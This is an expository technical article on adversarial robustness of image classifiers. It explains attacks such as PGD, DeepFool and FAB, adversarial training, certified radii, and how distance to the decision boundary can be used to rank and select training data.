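# Selecting Training Data by Its Vulnerability to Adversarial Perturbation

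## Decision boundaries, adversarial attacks and the choice of training data

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberate change to an input that makes a machine-learning classifier give a different answer. The change needed is much larger for some inputs than for others, and researchers have tried to use this difference to choose training data. They give each training example a vulnerability score, which is any number that ranks examples by how easily an attacker could change their predicted class. They then treat the most and least vulnerable examples differently, but disagree about which to focus on. Most of the experiments use image classifiers, so the inputs below are images.

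### Classifiers and their boundaries

A computer stores a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels as 3,072 numbers, one for each pixel's red, green and blue value. The picture is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and a classifier divides that space into regions. For an input $x$ and $K$ possible classes, the classifier computes $K$ raw scores, or logits, $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$ and predicts the class with the highest one. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest logits tie. An input that crosses the boundary gets a new predicted class. An input's robustness radius is its distance to the boundary, which is the size of the smallest change that takes it across.

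A picture can be very close to a decision boundary even when the classifier gets it right. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed the image classifier GoogLeNet's answer for a photograph by adding a pattern too faint for a person to notice.

An attacker who may repaint the whole picture can always win, so any test of robustness has to state a limit. The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the largest change that the attacker may make. Its meaning depends on the norm, the rule that turns 3,072 separate changes $\delta_1, \delta_2, \dots$ into a single size:

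$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_j |\delta_j| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j \delta_j^2}$$

The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest change it makes to any one value, and the ℓ2 norm is its ordinary straight-line length. For small pictures the usual ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, which lets the attacker shift every colour value by up to 8 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, about 3% of the range. Some papers write this budget as 0.031 or 8. A perturbation that changes all 3,072 values by the full 8/255 has an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74, more than three times the common ℓ2 budget of 0.5. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 could instead change a single colour value by about 16 times the ℓ∞ limit. An example can therefore look vulnerable in one norm and fairly safe in the other.

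### How an attack works

Attackers can't try every permitted change to an input, so they follow the gradient of the loss. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly a model with parameters $\theta$ does on an input $x$ whose true label is $y$. Training adjusts $\theta$ to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps $\theta$ fixed and adjusts $x$ to raise it.

The standard way to do this is projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes repeated small steps that raise the loss while staying within the perturbation budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the reference attack for the field. In slightly simplified notation, one step under an ℓ∞ budget is

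$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each colour value, the direction in which the loss rises and how steeply. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every value moves up or down by the same step size $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ then brings any value that is more than $\epsilon$ from the original picture back within that limit. Under an ℓ2 budget, the attack moves along the gradient itself instead of its sign. In both cases the steps are chosen to increase the loss, although the method is called projected gradient descent.

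*Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) uses the routine settings of a budget of 8/255, a step size of 2/255 and 10 steps. Four steps in one direction reach the edge of the budget, and the other six let the attack change direction. A single step the size of the full budget, $\epsilon$, is the fast gradient sign method, an older attack from Goodfellow and his co-authors. Even one step can defeat a network with no defence. Mądry and colleagues trained such a network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and it classified 99.2% of unaltered test digits correctly. One step with a budget of 0.3 of the brightness range cut this to 6.4%.

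### Standard and adversarial training

Standard training looks for parameters that make the average loss on unaltered examples small. Adversarial training trains on examples after an attack has raised their loss. Mądry and colleagues express the aim as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. In practice, for each minibatch of about a hundred examples, the training program runs PGD on every example against the current model, then updates $\theta$ on the perturbed pictures. When an example comes up again, the program runs a new attack on it because the model has changed.

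A network needs more capacity for adversarial training than for standard training. Mądry and colleagues illustrate this with two groups of dots on a page. A straight line can separate the dots and still cut through the small squares that mark where an ℓ∞ attacker could move them. Separating the squares takes a more winding boundary, which takes more capacity to represent. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, the networks learned to predict the same class for every input.

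*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) introduces TRADES, a variant of adversarial training whose loss has two terms. The first penalizes misclassifying the unaltered example, and the second penalizes differences between the model's outputs on the perturbed and unaltered examples. Developers set the weight on the second term, $1/\lambda$, to choose how much accuracy on ordinary inputs to give up for robustness.

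Adversarial training is also slow. Zhang and colleagues estimate that it typically takes more than ten times as long as standard training. *Adversarial Coreset Selection for Efficient Robust Training* (2022) attributes most of this time to attacking the entire training set again in every epoch (each full pass through the data). Much of the interest in selecting data comes from wanting to reduce this time. A method that attacks a quarter of the examples is useful even if it only matches the robustness of ordinary adversarial training.

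### Datasets and measures

Most of the results come from three image datasets. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplane, cat and truck, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in 100 classes, with only 500 training images per class. ImageNet is a far larger collection of photographs from the web. Researchers normally use the name to mean the competition version, which has 1,000 categories and about 1.4 million labelled images (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*).

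Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and perturbation budget. High clean accuracy does not imply high robust accuracy. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) reports an undefended face-recognition network with a clean accuracy of 95.8% and a robust accuracy of 0% at a budget of 0.031.

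Distance to the boundary connects the two measures. Zhang and colleagues split the errors a model makes under attack into two groups:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}} = \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}} + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$$

Here $\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}$ is the share of inputs that the model gets wrong without any attack, and $\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share that it gets right but that lie within $\epsilon$ of the decision boundary. For a model with good clean accuracy, improving robustness mostly means moving the boundary more than $\epsilon$ away from correctly classified inputs.

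In practice nobody knows exactly which inputs lie in the strip, because a stronger attack might succeed where another failed. Accuracy under any particular attack is therefore an upper limit on true robust accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained adversarially had an accuracy of 56.1% against a single gradient step, 50.0% against 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% against 20 steps.

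Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack to make robust accuracy figures comparable. It combines four strong attacks and needs no tuning for each new model. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, and one uses random search without gradients. An image counts as an error if any of the four attacks succeeds on it. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences. They ran it on 49 published models and found lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for 8.

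One cause of these inflated figures is very large logits, which make the gradient of the usual loss round to zero and leave PGD with no direction to follow. The model then seems robust although its boundary has not moved. Scoring training examples for vulnerability with the same attack would therefore wrongly mark them as safe.

Making a classifier more robust usually lowers its clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues construct an extreme case in which inputs lie evenly along a line and the true class switches every $\epsilon$. A perfect classifier makes no errors on unaltered inputs, but an attacker can always fool it because every input lies within reach of a switch. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, and no attack makes it worse. Real image classes presumably do not alternate so finely, and the example proves only that a trade-off can exist. The experiments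 are better evidence that it exists for the models people train. On CIFAR-10, as they raised the TRADES weight from 0.1 to 5, robust accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 26.5% to 50.6% and clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives a wider view, covering 186 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests defences with AutoAttack. The last column compares each model's clean accuracy with that of a similar network after standard training. This column is approximate because Bunzel had to use a related architecture for about half of the models.

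| Dataset and budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The most robust model on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ list has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.3%. The highest achievable robust accuracy is probably below 100%. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) includes a small test in which people scored about 90% on CIFAR-10 pictures that AutoAttack had altered. The paper attributes their errors to the roughly one in ten altered pictures that no longer fit their original label.

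### Including, perturbing and weighting

Two policies for using vulnerability scores pull in opposite directions. One keeps the examples far from the boundary because they are hard to attack. EasyCore, the method of Ramesh, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *The Easy Path to Robustness*, is of this kind. The opposite policy concentrates on the examples near the boundary because they are where the model fails, as *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* does. Put like that, one of them ought to be wrong. But "concentrating on" an example can mean several things, and it helps to write them into one formula:

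$$\min_\theta \sum_{i \in C} w_i \, L(\theta, x_i + \delta_i, y_i)$$

The set $C$ contains the training examples. The perturbation $\delta_i$ is zero if example $i$ is left unaltered, and otherwise comes from an attack such as PGD. The weight $w_i$ sets how much the example counts. A vulnerability score can be used to choose any of the three.

A coreset is a subset of a training set used in place of the whole. Examples outside the coreset have no influence on the model, whether or not they are perturbed. EasyCore selects a coreset, and so does *Adversarial Coreset Selection*, which runs the usual adversarial training on fewer examples to save time.

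Some methods keep every example in the training set and use a vulnerability score to choose which ones to perturb. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (Asante, Tetteh and colleagues, 2026) perturbs only 20–30% of each minibatch and trains on the rest unchanged. *Do we need entire training data for adversarial training?* (2023) applies a simple attack to every training example, then trains adversarially on the vulnerable ones and normally on the others. It reports comparable robustness with training 2 to 3.5 times faster.

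An example can stay in the training set with a lower weight, and dropping it is equivalent to setting that weight to zero. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, take a similar approach to hard examples, those that a model learns late or only by memorising. They soften each example's label in proportion to its difficulty, so that the model need not become fully confident about it. This changes the target $y_i$ rather than the weight $w_i$, but it has the same purpose of keeping what is useful in the example while limiting the damage from memorising it.

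Separating these choices resolves some of the disagreement. A developer could follow both policies by dropping the hardest examples from the training set, then spending the attack computation on the most vulnerable of those that remain. The policies conflict only when they apply to the same choice. Lee and colleagues find that hard examples lower robust accuracy in adversarial training, and a method that favors examples near the decision boundary may be emphasizing those same examples. Whether they are the same has to be tested, since an image can be slow to learn because its label is wrong and not because an attacker could easily push it across the boundary. It remains unclear when each policy raises robust accuracy, for which of these choices, and how much it lowers clean accuracy.

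## What distance to the boundary says about a point's vulnerability

Since the robustness radius is the distance to the decision boundary, an input farther from the boundary needs a larger change to push it across, as long as the model and the norm stay fixed. This is true by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, define robustness at a point as a minimum, which for a general norm $p$ is

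$$r_p(x) = \min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{k}(x+\delta) \neq \hat{k}(x)$$

where $\hat{k}(x)$ is the predicted class. Suppose one training image has a radius of 0.3 and another has a radius of 0.6. An attacker with a budget of 0.4 can change the model's answer on the first image but not on the second, however good the attack is. No budget is large enough for the second image and too small for the first.

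The definition uses the predicted class, whether or not the prediction is right. Brau, Piras and colleagues point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) that a model that is confidently wrong about an input can stay wrong throughout a wide neighbourhood. A picture of a cat mislabelled "truck" may be far from the boundary because the model confidently classifies it as a cat, and a score based on plain distance would then rank it among the safest examples. Xu, Sun and colleagues avoid this in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) by defining the distance only for correctly classified examples. The radius also doesn't indicate how long an attacker needs to find the change.

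Experiments are still needed to find out how well anyone can estimate the distance and what training does to it.

### A linear classifier

For a linear classifier, the distance to the boundary has an exact formula. Suppose the sign of a raw score $w \cdot x + b$ decides between two classes, so the boundary is the line (or hyperplane) where the score is zero. Adding $\delta$ to the input changes the score by $w \cdot \delta$, and the attacker wants the smallest $\delta$ that brings the score to zero.

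Under an ℓ2 budget the cheapest route is straight along $w$, where a step of length $t$ changes the score by $t\|w\|_2$. Under an ℓ∞ budget the attacker can move every coordinate by $t$ at no extra cost, each in the direction that helps. The score then changes by $t(|w_1| + |w_2| + \dots)$, which is $t\|w\|_1$. The distances are therefore

$$r_2(x) = \frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\|w\|_2} \qquad\qquad r_\infty(x) = \frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\|w\|_1}$$

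For $w = (3, 4)$ and $b = -5$, the two norms of $w$ are 5 and 7.

| Point | Raw score | ℓ2 distance | ℓ∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 20 | 4 | 2.86 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0.4 | 0.29 |

The smallest ℓ2 attack on (3, 4) subtracts (2.4, 3.2) and lands on the boundary at (0.6, 0.8). The smallest ℓ∞ attack subtracts 2.86 from both coordinates.

Doubling $w$ and $b$ leaves the boundary and all the predictions the same, but raises the raw score at (3, 4) from 20 to 40. The distance is still 4, because the norm of $w$ doubles too. To get a distance from a raw score, we therefore have to divide it by the steepness of the function that produced it.

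The gap between the two norms is much wider for images. If all 3,072 weights of a linear CIFAR-10 classifier had the same size, $\|w\|_1$ would be about 55 times $\|w\|_2$. Each point's ℓ∞ distance to the boundary would then be about 55 times smaller than its ℓ2 distance, because tiny changes to many colour values add up to a large change in the score.

With two classes, switching norms divides every distance by the same factor, so the ranking of examples cannot change. With more classes it can. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues show that a linear classifier then has one hyperplane for each rival class, and that the robustness radius is the distance to the nearest of them:

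$$r_p(x) = \min_{k \neq c} \frac{f_c(x) - f_k(x)}{\|w_c - w_k\|_q}$$

Here $c$ is the predicted class, and $q$ is 2 for ℓ2 attacks and 1 for ℓ∞ attacks. The nearest rival need not be the class with the second-highest score, since the gap between a lower-scoring class and the predicted class may shrink faster as the input changes.

As an example, let the predicted class lead rival A by $5x_1$ and rival B by $3x_1 + 4x_2$.

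| Point | Lead over A | Lead over B | ℓ2 distance | ℓ∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1.75) | 5 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 0) | 10 | 6 | 1.2 | 0.86 |

The safer point is (2, 0) against an ℓ2 attacker and (1, 1.75) against an ℓ∞ attacker. A developer who keeps only the least vulnerable examples would therefore keep a different point for each attacker, even with the same model and data.

### Steep functions and large margins

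A neural network's score is not linear, and its steepness varies from place to place. The distance then has no simple formula, but it does have a lower bound. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, prove that

$$r_p(x) \geq \min_{j \neq c} \frac{f_c(x) - f_j(x)}{L_j}$$

where $L_j$ is the Lipschitz constant of the score difference $f_c - f_j$, meaning the most that the difference can change per unit of distance. The argument is short. If the predicted class leads by 10 and the lead can shrink by at most 2 per unit, an attacker has to travel at least 5 units to bring it to zero. In the linear case the lead shrinks at the maximum rate all the way, and the bound becomes the exact distance.

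If a single constant $L$ covers every rival class, the bound guarantees a correctly classified example a radius equal to its logit margin (the true class's raw score minus the highest other score) divided by $L$. An example with a logit margin of 10 in a network with $L = 200$ has a guaranteed radius of only 0.05, while an example with a margin of 1 in a network with $L = 2$ has a guaranteed radius of 0.5. The first example may still be farther from its boundary than the second, since the function need not be steep near it, but its large margin does not establish that. Brau and colleagues add that a standard network can have a much larger margin than one with a controlled Lipschitz constant, yet that margin can fall to zero within a far smaller distance.

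The quality of the bound depends on how accurately $L$ is estimated, which is hard to do for an ordinary network. Multiplying the constants of the separate layers usually gives a value that is far too large. Twenty layers that can each double a distance give a constant of more than a million, even if the network never stretches any distance by that much. A constant that only has to hold in the region around the example can be smaller than one for the whole input space, which improves the bound. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (2017) reports guarantees up to eight times better with local constants than with global ones.

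Computing the exact distance to the boundary is impractical. Brau and colleagues note that complete verification, which either proves that no perturbation within a given size limit changes the network's prediction or finds one that does, is NP-complete for common networks. In practice, the distance is known only to lie between a proven lower bound and the length of the shortest perturbation that an attack has found.

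Another approach is to build the network so that $L$ is known in advance. If every layer is 1-Lipschitz, meaning it never increases the distance between two inputs, then the whole network is too. The logit margin divided by $\sqrt{2}$ is then a guaranteed ℓ2 radius for any correctly classified input. The $\sqrt{2}$ appears because two logits can move in opposite directions at once. The divisor is the same for every example, so ranking examples by logit margin also ranks them by guaranteed radius, which is not assured in an ordinary network. 1-Lipschitz networks were small for a long time, but Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, trained versions with 1 to 2 billion parameters on ImageNet.

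### Distances in trained networks

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured how far real images lie from the boundary. They compared ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70, each with standard training and with adversarial training at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. They used 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, that all the networks classified correctly.

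For each image, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the predicted class, then the next shortest at right angles to the first, and so on until they had 50 directions. They also drew random directions within the space that these perturbations span and found the boundary along each one.

Paiton and colleagues report the results as accuracies. At a perturbation length of 0.25, accuracy was 1.91% for the standard network and 79.93% for the adversarially trained one. At 0.5 it was 0% and 65.4%. These figures are each network's clean accuracy (95.25% and 90.83%) multiplied by the share of the 100 images that the shortest perturbation left unharmed at that length. Dividing by clean accuracy gives the number of images that lay beyond each distance:

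| ℓ2 distance | Images beyond it, standard training | Images beyond it, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54 | 95 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 88 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 72 |
| 1 | 0 | 40 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 |

The median distance to the boundary was between 0.1 and 0.25 after standard training and between 0.5 and 1 after adversarial training. Paiton and colleagues correctly state in their introduction that adversarial training increases the distance and reduces the boundary's curvature. In their abstract, they mistakenly write that both "reduce".

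The linear formulas treat the boundary as flat. Paiton and colleagues measured the boundary's curvature for 50 of the images, at boundary points in ten directions per image, using ResNet-50s with smooth activation functions so that second derivatives exist. The boundary was flatter after adversarial training, most clearly in the directions that attacks use. The linear formulas should therefore be more accurate for an adversarially trained network than for a standard one. The training method affected both distance and curvature much more than the architecture did.

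The images were also close to the boundary in several directions. In the standard network, 89 of the 100 images had a boundary point within 0.25 even in the tenth direction, at right angles to the previous nine, and all 100 had one within 0.5. Since 0.5 is the usual ℓ2 budget, a yes-or-no test at that budget would classify every image as vulnerable, so it could not rank them. The distances still differ, but they fall in such a narrow range that small estimation errors could reorder many examples.

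The measured distances are the lengths of perturbations that a search found, so the true distances may be shorter. Paiton and colleagues used only one trained network of each kind for CIFAR-10, although repeats with five random seeds on MNIST varied little. They also left out misclassified images. Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, found that these lie much closer to the boundary on average than correctly classified images, after both standard and adversarial training.

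Mickisch and colleagues also found that most images misclassified in one epoch had been misclassified in the epoch before. Images that a network keeps getting wrong are thus often close to its boundary, which suggests at least some overlap between hard examples and examples near the boundary. However, Mickisch and colleagues measured average distances, so we cannot tell from their results how many hard examples are far from the boundary.

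### A moving boundary

A point's robustness radius depends on the model and changes as the model trains. Mickisch and colleagues tracked the average distance to the boundary over 40 epochs of training on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing, using an attack to estimate it on 1,000 training and 1,000 test images. The average rose sharply after the first epoch, then fell for the rest of standard training, even after accuracy was already high. It fell in both ℓ2 and ℓ∞, and by about as much for training images as for test images.

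When they replaced half of each batch with PGD examples, the average distance declined only slightly and stayed fairly high. The ℓ2 distances also stayed high, even though the training attacks used ℓ∞ perturbations. The two norms can rank individual examples differently, but here training against ℓ∞ attacks helped with both.

Averages hide movement in opposite directions. Xu and colleagues derived a formula for how fast the boundary moves relative to a single example. Write $m$ for the logit margin, $\hat{x}$ for the boundary point nearest to $x$, and $\theta'$ for the direction in which training is changing the parameters. The distance then changes at the rate

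$$\frac{d\,r_p(x)}{dt} = \frac{\nabla_\theta m(\hat{x}) \cdot \theta'}{\|\nabla_x m(\hat{x})\|_q}$$

The numerator is how fast the update raises the logit margin at the boundary point. If it is positive, that point ends up on the correct side and the boundary moves away from the example. The denominator is the steepness of the margin at that point, as in the linear formula, so the same increase in margin moves the boundary less where the margin is steeper.

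They applied the formula to one step of ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They started from two partly trained ResNet-18s, one with 0% robust accuracy and one with 42%. The step was meant to make the examples in its batch safer, but it moved the boundary towards 28.8% of the correctly classified ones within 8/255 of the boundary in the first network, and 29.4% in the second.

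An example's distance to the boundary may shrink in one training step and recover in the next. Still, a vulnerability score can go out of date quickly. A developer who scores the data once, perhaps with a different network, assumes that the ranking will hold for the model trained on it. Neither Mickisch and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues measured how stable the ranking is.

### Equal distances, different vulnerability

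By definition, two examples with the same robustness radius are equally vulnerable at every budget in that norm. Nayak, Rawal and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Approach to Measure Sample-level Adversarial Vulnerability*, argue that distance is not enough, because examples at similar distances can differ in vulnerability. They disagree mostly because they define vulnerability differently. They measure it by the number of steps an attack needs to change the prediction, and they estimate distance by the length of the perturbation the attack finds. Two examples can be equally far from the boundary, but an attack will take more steps on one it reaches by a winding path than on one it reaches by a straight path. This difference matters when an attacker has limited time, but it does not contradict the definition.

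Their second measure is how much the model relies on high image frequencies, which carry fine texture and sharp edges rather than broad shapes. They strip away the highest frequency bands of an image one at a time until the model's prediction changes. If it changes early, the model depended on fine detail, which many attacks alter most. Nayak and colleagues scale this measure and the distance to run from 0 to 1, with 1 the least vulnerable, and combine them in a trust score. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it is the harmonic mean

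$$T = \frac{2\,\hat{d}\,\hat{F}}{\hat{d} + \hat{F}}$$

where $\hat{d}$ is the scaled distance and $\hat{F}$ the scaled frequency measure. An image with a distance of 0.8 and a frequency value of 0.2 gets 0.32, well below the ordinary average of 0.5, so a high trust score requires both values to be fairly high.

As a first test, they used each score to flag untrustworthy CIFAR-10 images and measured the share of flagged images that the model had misclassified. For an adversarially trained ResNet-18, with PGD estimating the distance, the share was 23.5% for distance alone, 29.8% for frequency alone and 35.2% for the trust score. With DeepFool, the attack of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, it was 32.7% for distance alone and 36.2% for the trust score. The trust score's advantage over distance alone thus shrank from 11.7 points to 3.5, so the frequency measure may help partly by compensating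 for a poor estimate of distance.

Nayak and colleagues also used the trust score to choose training data. A small student network, MobileNet-V2, learned from the outputs of a robust ResNet-18 on a few images per class. The rule kept the least vulnerable images, those with the highest trust scores in each class, which are far from the ResNet-18's boundary and depend little on fine detail. They compared this rule with random choice and with choosing the images closest to the boundary. They describe no attack on the student, so the percentages they report are evidently clean accuracy on CIFAR-10.

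| Images per class | Random | Closest to the boundary | Highest trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 27.06% | 24.19% | 41.63% |
| 120 | 37.48% | 24.34% | 44.64% |
| 150 | 46.10% | 22.87% | 50.38% |

The images closest to the boundary made a poor training set at every size, and adding more of them did not help. The trust score's lead over random choice fell from 14.6 points to 4.3 as the sets grew. The largest set has only 1,500 of the 50,000 training images, so the lead might vanish at more ordinary sizes.

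The random results are also erratic. With another setting of the distillation temperature, which controls how soft the larger network's outputs are, random choice scored 25.42%, 22.98% and 41.59% at the three sizes. Nayak and colleagues report a single figure for each case, with no spread over repeated runs, so some of the differences may be luck. They did not test choosing the images farthest from the boundary by distance alone, so the comparison does not show how much of any benefit comes from the frequency measure and how much from avoiding the boundary.

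## Measuring distance by attacking the point

Ranking training images by their distance to the decision boundary requires a distance for every image, and nobody can compute exact distances for a deep network on that scale. Many image classifiers consist largely of ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Within a region of inputs where no unit switches between these two states, the network is linear and the formula for linear classifiers applies. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) uses this to get exact distances for some inputs. If the decision boundary within an input's region is closer than the region's edge, the distance to that boundary is the robustness radius. Otherwise the nearest boundary may lie in another region, and 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, though not all can occur.

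Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, note that an exact solver could take a few hours to process one input to a network with 300 hidden units. Solvers have improved since, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) still calls networks with more than a few million neurons a challenge. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, gave a leading verifier up to five minutes to decide whether one small greyscale image was safe at one perturbation budget. At five minutes each, checking CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would take 174 days and give a yes or no for each image rather than a distance.

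Attacks and certificates give bounds on the distance instead. A successful attack gives an upper bound, while a failed one gives no bound. A certificate, a proof that no perturbation up to some size changes the prediction, gives a lower bound. We can be certain which of two images has the smaller distance only when one image's upper bound is below the other's lower bound. If image A's distance is between 0.1 and 0.3 and image B's is between 0.2 and 0.5, either could be smaller.

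### DeepFool

DeepFool, the attack that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced, applies the linear formula repeatedly. Let $c$ be the class predicted for the original image. At the current point $x_i$, the attack does the following:

1. For each rival class $k$, it computes the score gap and the gradient of that gap.
2. It estimates the distance to each rival's boundary as if the scores were linear:
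$$d_k = \frac{|f_k(x_i) - f_c(x_i)|}{\|\nabla f_k(x_i) - \nabla f_c(x_i)\|_2}$$
3. It moves straight to the nearest of these estimated boundaries.
4. If the prediction has not changed, it starts again from the new point.

Here is one step with two rivals:

| Rival | Score gap | Norm of gradient difference | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 6 | 0.5 |

The logit margin measures only the gap to A, which is 2. B's boundary is four times closer than A's because the gap to B shrinks six times as fast, so DeepFool moves the point 0.5 towards B.

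In a linear network, that step would reach the boundary. Suppose in this network a gap of 0.6 remains at the new point, where the gradient norm is 4. The attack moves another 0.15, so the total perturbation is now at most 0.65 long (shorter if the second step changed direction). DeepFool also lengthens the final perturbation by 2% to make sure it crosses the boundary rather than ending on it. For an ℓ∞ distance, it uses the ℓ1 norm of the gradient difference, as in the linear case.

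Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the attack usually needed fewer than three steps. On a 2015 laptop, it took 0.22 seconds per image for a small CIFAR-10 network and 1.1 seconds for a larger one. Each step needs gradients for all the classes, so the computation grows with the number of classes.

They also acknowledge that DeepFool may miss the shortest perturbation. It stops at the first boundary it crosses, and each step starts where the last one ended, without any correction back towards the original image.

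### Shorter perturbations

Later attacks add that pull. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) introduced FAB, the part of AutoAttack that searches for the smallest perturbation. FAB estimates the nearest boundary as DeepFool does, but it finds two points on that boundary, the one closest to the current image and the one closest to the original, and moves to a weighted average of them. When it crosses the boundary, it goes a tenth of the way back to the original image and continues from there. At the end, it searches along the line between the original and the best altered image for the point where the scores tie.

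With ten restarts, FAB took about 1.2 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, or about 17 hours for a training set of 50,000. A single run of FAB gives a distance, while PGD tests one budget at a time and has to be repeated at several budgets to estimate a distance.

FAB also avoids the failure that very large logits cause in PGD, because scaling the logits does not change FAB's distance estimates. Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 network with this problem at a budget of 8/255. PGD left a robust accuracy of 90.2%, and FAB left 0.3%. Dividing the logits by a million lowered the accuracy under PGD to 12.9%, or 2.5% with a longer step.

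*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of attacks. For each image it kept the shortest perturbation that any attack had found, then scored each attack by how close it came to this best result across all perturbation budgets. A score of 100% means matching the best result on every image. On five CIFAR-10 models, DeepFool scored 40.6% in ℓ2 and 46.8% in ℓ∞, while the best attacks scored 92.9% and 97.6%. The score compares curves of robust accuracy, so it does not directly measure how much too long DeepFool's perturbations were. Another library's version of DeepFool scored only 32.3% in ℓ2, so a DeepFool distance also depends on the implementation.

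Since every successful attack gives a valid upper bound on the distance, a developer can run several and keep the shortest perturbation for each image. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, looked for the combinations of attacks that do this best with a limited number of passes, where a pass is one forward or backward run of the network. On 13 models not used to choose the combinations, 4,000 passes per image gave ℓ2 scores between 96.7% and 99.9%, measured against the best result from their full pool of attacks. The true distances could be shorter than that best result.

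That accuracy requires a lot of computation. An epoch of adversarial training with 10 PGD steps takes about 22 passes per image, so 4,000 passes per image are equivalent to roughly 180 epochs. This is too much to run on the full training set when the goal of selecting data is to save training time.

### Certified radii

A certified radius is wrong in the safe direction, because the true distance can only be longer. Fast-Lin, one of two methods from Weng and colleagues, shows how such a proof works. Suppose that within the permitted perturbations a ReLU unit's input $y$ can be anything from −1 to 3. The unit's output bends at zero, but it always lies between two parallel lines:

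$$0.75\,y \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(y) \;\le\; 0.75\,(y+1)$$

Carrying such lines through all the layers gives linear upper and lower bounds on the network's scores. If the bounds guarantee that the true class scores higher than every other class, no permitted perturbation can change the prediction. The certified radius is the largest perturbation size for which the bounds guarantee this. As the size grows, more units could be in either state, and the bounds get looser.

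On small networks the certified radii were within a factor of two or three of the exact distances, and Weng and colleagues obtained them more than 10,000 times faster. For networks with over 10,000 neurons, their method took tens of seconds per image on one processor core. They also proved that, for ℓ1 distances, no polynomial-time method can guarantee to come closer than a factor of about $\ln n$ to the exact distance for a network of $n$ neurons, unless P = NP (which would mean that many problems thought to be intractable have fast solutions). For 10,000 neurons, $\ln n$ is about 9.

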